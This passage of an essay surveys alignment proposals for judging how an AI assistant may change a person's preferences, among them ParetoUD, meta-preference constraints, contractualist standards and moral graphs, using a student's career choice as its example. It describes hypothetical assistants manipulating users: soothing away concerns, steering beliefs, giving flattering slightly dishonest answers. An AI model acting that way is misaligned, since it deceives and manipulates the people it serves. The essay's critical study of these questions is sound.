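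The ability to stop protects the student only if she might want to use it, and the assistant can influence whether she wants to. A charming assistant could let her stop at any time because it predicts that she won't. People also sometimes have good reasons to give up the ability to stop, as when someone asks a clinic to lock away his phone for a month. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point for an account of legitimacy and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

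Franklin and colleagues give more weight to what the person herself thinks of the process. They separate permissible preference change from manipulation, and they gather existing tests for telling them apart rather than proposing their own. Under one test, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage someone's capacity for reflective choice. Another rules out "sludge", design that discourages people from acting in their own interest or encourages them to defeat their own aims. If the student had to get through six screens to reach the medical school form and only one to reach the engineering form, the assistant's designers would need to justify the difference. They could find and remove this kind of obstacle without a theory of her deepest values.

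The assistant could also ask her in advance whether she wants to hear facts that may put her off medicine. Her answer would be a meta-preference, a preference about how her preferences change. Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of preference change must consider meta-preferences, but they also say a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If she mildly prefers to know the facts but desperately wants to keep her ambition, somebody still has to weigh the two.

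Kanwal and Tran try to turn meta-preferences into formal constraints on an AI's policy. They would limit the AI's total influence and forbid it to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which someone's preferences depend. This second constraint gives the clearest guidance about the student, because it rules out a soothing answer that makes her beliefs about the job less accurate. They also want the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what that person wants, which is a reason not to hurry the student into either career.

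Two of their other constraints could do harm. One limits conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values. An honest answer might set the student's ambition against her hopes for family life and leave her torn for a year, so a strict limit on conflict would give the AI a reason to keep her ignorant. The other requires that the person endorse the outcome, judged by the preferences she has at the end of the period, which a successful manipulation would already have changed. Alice's assistant, which soothed away her concern about her diet, would easily meet this requirement. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer window, which would catch only manipulation that wears off.

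Judging how preferences change, instead of where they start, therefore requires a prior view of which influences are acceptable. Ammann, like Franklin and colleagues, broadly favours influence that people can understand, reflect on and resist, which is a moral assumption, though a fairly modest one.

### Requiring agreement between possible selves

Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD partly to avoid having to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let θ be one of the cognitive states that the student could come to have, and let EU_θ(π) be the total score that she would expect policy π to earn, judged from that state. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

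EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

so every version of her must think it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. The "Pareto" part then discards any policy that passes this test if another passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for one.

The following scores are invented. One version of the student wants to be a doctor and the other has come to want engineering.

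| Policy | Wants medicine | Wants engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Talk her into engineering | 2 | 30 |
| Answer honestly | 9 | 25 |
| Arrange a week on a ward | 12 | 14 |
| Arrange a week on a ward and a week at an engineering firm | 12 | 18 |

The version that wants medicine vetoes both the sales talk and the honest answer, because each scores below 10. Neither version vetoes the week on a ward, but adding a week at an engineering firm is better for one version and no worse for the other, so ParetoUD selects both weeks. That seems a sensible plan for an assistant to arrange. However, the rule forbids the honest answer because it falls one point short for one version, even though the other would gain 15.

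ParetoUD doesn't privilege any of a person's preferences, and it permits some influence on them. For example, it can allow treatment for a fear of blood if the person wants to overcome the fear and would be glad afterwards to have done so. A ban on all influence would forbid this treatment.

When a person's possible selves disagree more sharply, inaction may be the only policy left, as happens with Bob and Diana. The rule protects Bob from an AI that can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories. But it also makes Diana's AI trainer useless to her, because tired Diana vetoes the nudges that can get her off the couch.

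Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, which they attribute to inaction always passing the test. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Pareto part rules out inaction whenever a better policy also passes. ParetoUD is left with inaction because other policies become less likely to pass as more selves have a veto.

Choosing which selves count is a further problem. A state is reachable in this model if some policy of the AI, even an appalling one, could bring it about. If the assistant could turn the student into the follower of a guru who forbids career advice, that follower would have a veto over career advice. The marine biologist she might have become in a fishing town would have no say unless the assistant could still turn her into that person. Her upbringing therefore affects the result because it helps determine which selves she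 can still become. Carroll and colleagues accept that the selves people aspire to may be unreachable, and say that including them would require further value judgments.

ParetoUD also depends on what counts as inaction. If the student takes silence as a bad sign, both versions of the student might score it 3. A flattering and slightly dishonest answer that both scored 4 would then pass the desirability test, although it would have failed when silence scored 10. Under this rule, influence is acceptable if every reachable self prefers it to doing nothing, so the rule offers less protection when doing nothing is worse.

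Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no policy except inaction passes, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. They conclude that designers face a trade-off between adding value cautiously, which risks favouring inaction, and making difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow normative standards, meaning criteria for how anyone in its role ought to behave, instead of aiming to satisfy someone's preferences. A good careers adviser, for example, doesn't need to discover what a client would want if nobody had ever influenced her, because knowing how to give advice is enough. An AI in that role would still learn the client's preferences, but as information it needs to advise her well.

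They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. It puts the person's underlying values ahead of passing requests, lets those values change, and avoids harming other people. By these standards, the student's assistant should tell her what the work is like and help her think about the choice between medicine and engineering without making it for her. If she asks at two in the morning before a chemistry exam, it might give a short answer and suggest talking properly the next day.

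People could reasonably disagree about these standards, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected to negotiate them. Their approach is broadly contractualist: a principle has authority because people could agree to it on fair terms. On a thin view, terms are fair if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position. On a thicker view, which they lean toward, a standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

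Students, parents, universities and AI companies might agree that a careers assistant must disclose who pays for its recommendations and must not hide a job's drawbacks. Even parents who want the assistant to steer their daughter into medicine have a reason to accept these rules, since without them a company could pay to steer her elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on limited rules like these far more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They see no great loss in each party running its own system when people can't agree and the system has little effect on outsiders. That may work well between households, but it is less reassuring within a household where the parents choose the student's assistant.

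Few people have time to negotiate every rule, so the agreement may have to be hypothetical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes the ideal as what rational people would agree to with perfect information and unlimited time. Since we can seldom work that out, the paper recommends approximations that balance accuracy against the computation they require. For example, an assistant could apply a fixed disclosure rule to a routine question and reason about what each party might accept in an unusual case. This makes contractualism more practical, but the result may depend on what the imagined negotiators wanted at the start, which is also a difficulty with idealised values.

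*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which represent a value together with its reasons and social context. It objects to preference rankings because someone who puts her career before her relationships gets the same ranking whether she does so out of ambition or social pressure. It also criticises lists of principles in ordinary language because they don't explain what a value is or how values relate to each other. A thick model might record that the student cares about medicine because she wants to comfort frightened people. The assistant could then give her an honest account of surgery and also mention speech therapy, which she may never have considered.

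Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. A thick model should distinguish values from addictions and passing fads. It should also distinguish changes that someone would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation or outside pressure. If it worked, it would supply much of what Ammann's approach needs. But Edelman and colleagues describe the thick-model approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and Kanwal and Tran complain that it lacks mechanisms for training a system to behave this way.

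Edelman and colleagues also argue that attempts to correct distorted preferences rely on outside judgments about what counts as a distortion. Their own proposal seems open to the same objection, because they want models to pick out what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", so what counts as a value depends partly on the majority's judgment. In a community where most people consider it a virtue for a wife to defer to her husband, the Deferential Wife's deference might well count as a legitimate value.

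The standard of a good assistant has a similar gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should let values grow through "normatively acceptable" exploration and reflection, without manipulating them, but they leave what counts as acceptable largely to collective agreement.

### Asking the public

Public deliberation is one way to reach such an agreement. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested a method with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A language model interviewed participants about what they thought mattered in responding to each of three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot, including one for advice about an abortion. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a particular situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a network called a moral graph.

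Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if the group hadn't judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ended up near the top, although the researchers hadn't told anyone to treat these people as experts.

A similar exercise could ask what an assistant should pay attention to when an 18-year-old has doubts about her career. Participants might decide that finding out what she enjoys when nobody is watching matters more than helping her keep a promise to her parents. The assistant would then ask her what she enjoys before it gave her the figures on night shifts. It wouldn't need to know what she would have wanted if she had grown up in another family.

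The trial is good evidence that people who disagree can find such a process fair. It is weaker evidence that the resulting values are wise, because most participants could be satisfied and mistaken. A sample of Americans also can't represent people elsewhere who use the same assistant. The interviewer was a language model, and if it was biased, it might have influenced the values it was supposed to record, much as the writing assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment influenced opinions.

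Klingefjord and colleagues want the process to be legitimate, so that the people affected endorse the values used, and robust, so that even a wealthy outsider can't easily sway the result. These requirements already distinguish between kinds of influence, since they allow participants to learn from each other's experience but don't allow an advertiser to buy the outcome.

### Fair procedures and oppressive agreement

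Critics can object to all of these proposals on the grounds that meta-preferences, professional standards and the opinions people express in deliberation are also socially shaped. The student's wish to hear the truth may have come from her mother, and the public's idea of good advice may have come from its schools and newspapers. If social shaping disqualifies a first-order preference, it seems to disqualify these too.

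The natural reply is that a fair procedure can give a decision authority even if upbringing shaped the preferences of the people who made it. Jurors bring their families' opinions into court, but we have reason to accept their verdict if both sides could present evidence, nobody bribed the jurors and the defendant can appeal. Reflective equilibrium similarly allows people to correct their beliefs without first finding beliefs that nobody taught them. This is a strong reply to the demand for an unshaped starting point, because hardly any human decision would meet it.

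A procedure that looks fair can still produce an oppressive result. Suppose the student lives in a town where almost everyone, including most young women, believes that women should be nurses and leave medicine to men. The town holds a calm, well-attended meeting and agrees that careers assistants should gently discourage girls from becoming doctors. The student may want to be content with nursing, so her meta-preferences support the change. Her reachable selves may all prefer gentle discouragement to silence. She can stop using the assistant at any time, but she sees no reason to.

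Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to the harm, or even following whoever objects most strongly. Either approach would help a girl who complained about the town's rule but would do little for one who had accepted it, as Vasanti had accepted violence from her husband.

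The thicker version of contractualism does better, because a girl could reasonably reject the rule whether or not she actually does. But to call her rejection reasonable, we need a view about what the town owes her, and we can't get that view from the town's meeting if everyone there thinks she is owed nothing more.

A defender of fair procedures can accept this and add a few guarantees that no meeting may vote away. These could forbid assistants to lie about which careers are open to someone, and forbid the town to punish her for leaving or talking to outsiders. The guarantees resemble the thin standard of autonomy and wouldn't stop the town from discouraging her. But if she asked whether women elsewhere become doctors, her assistant would have to say they do.
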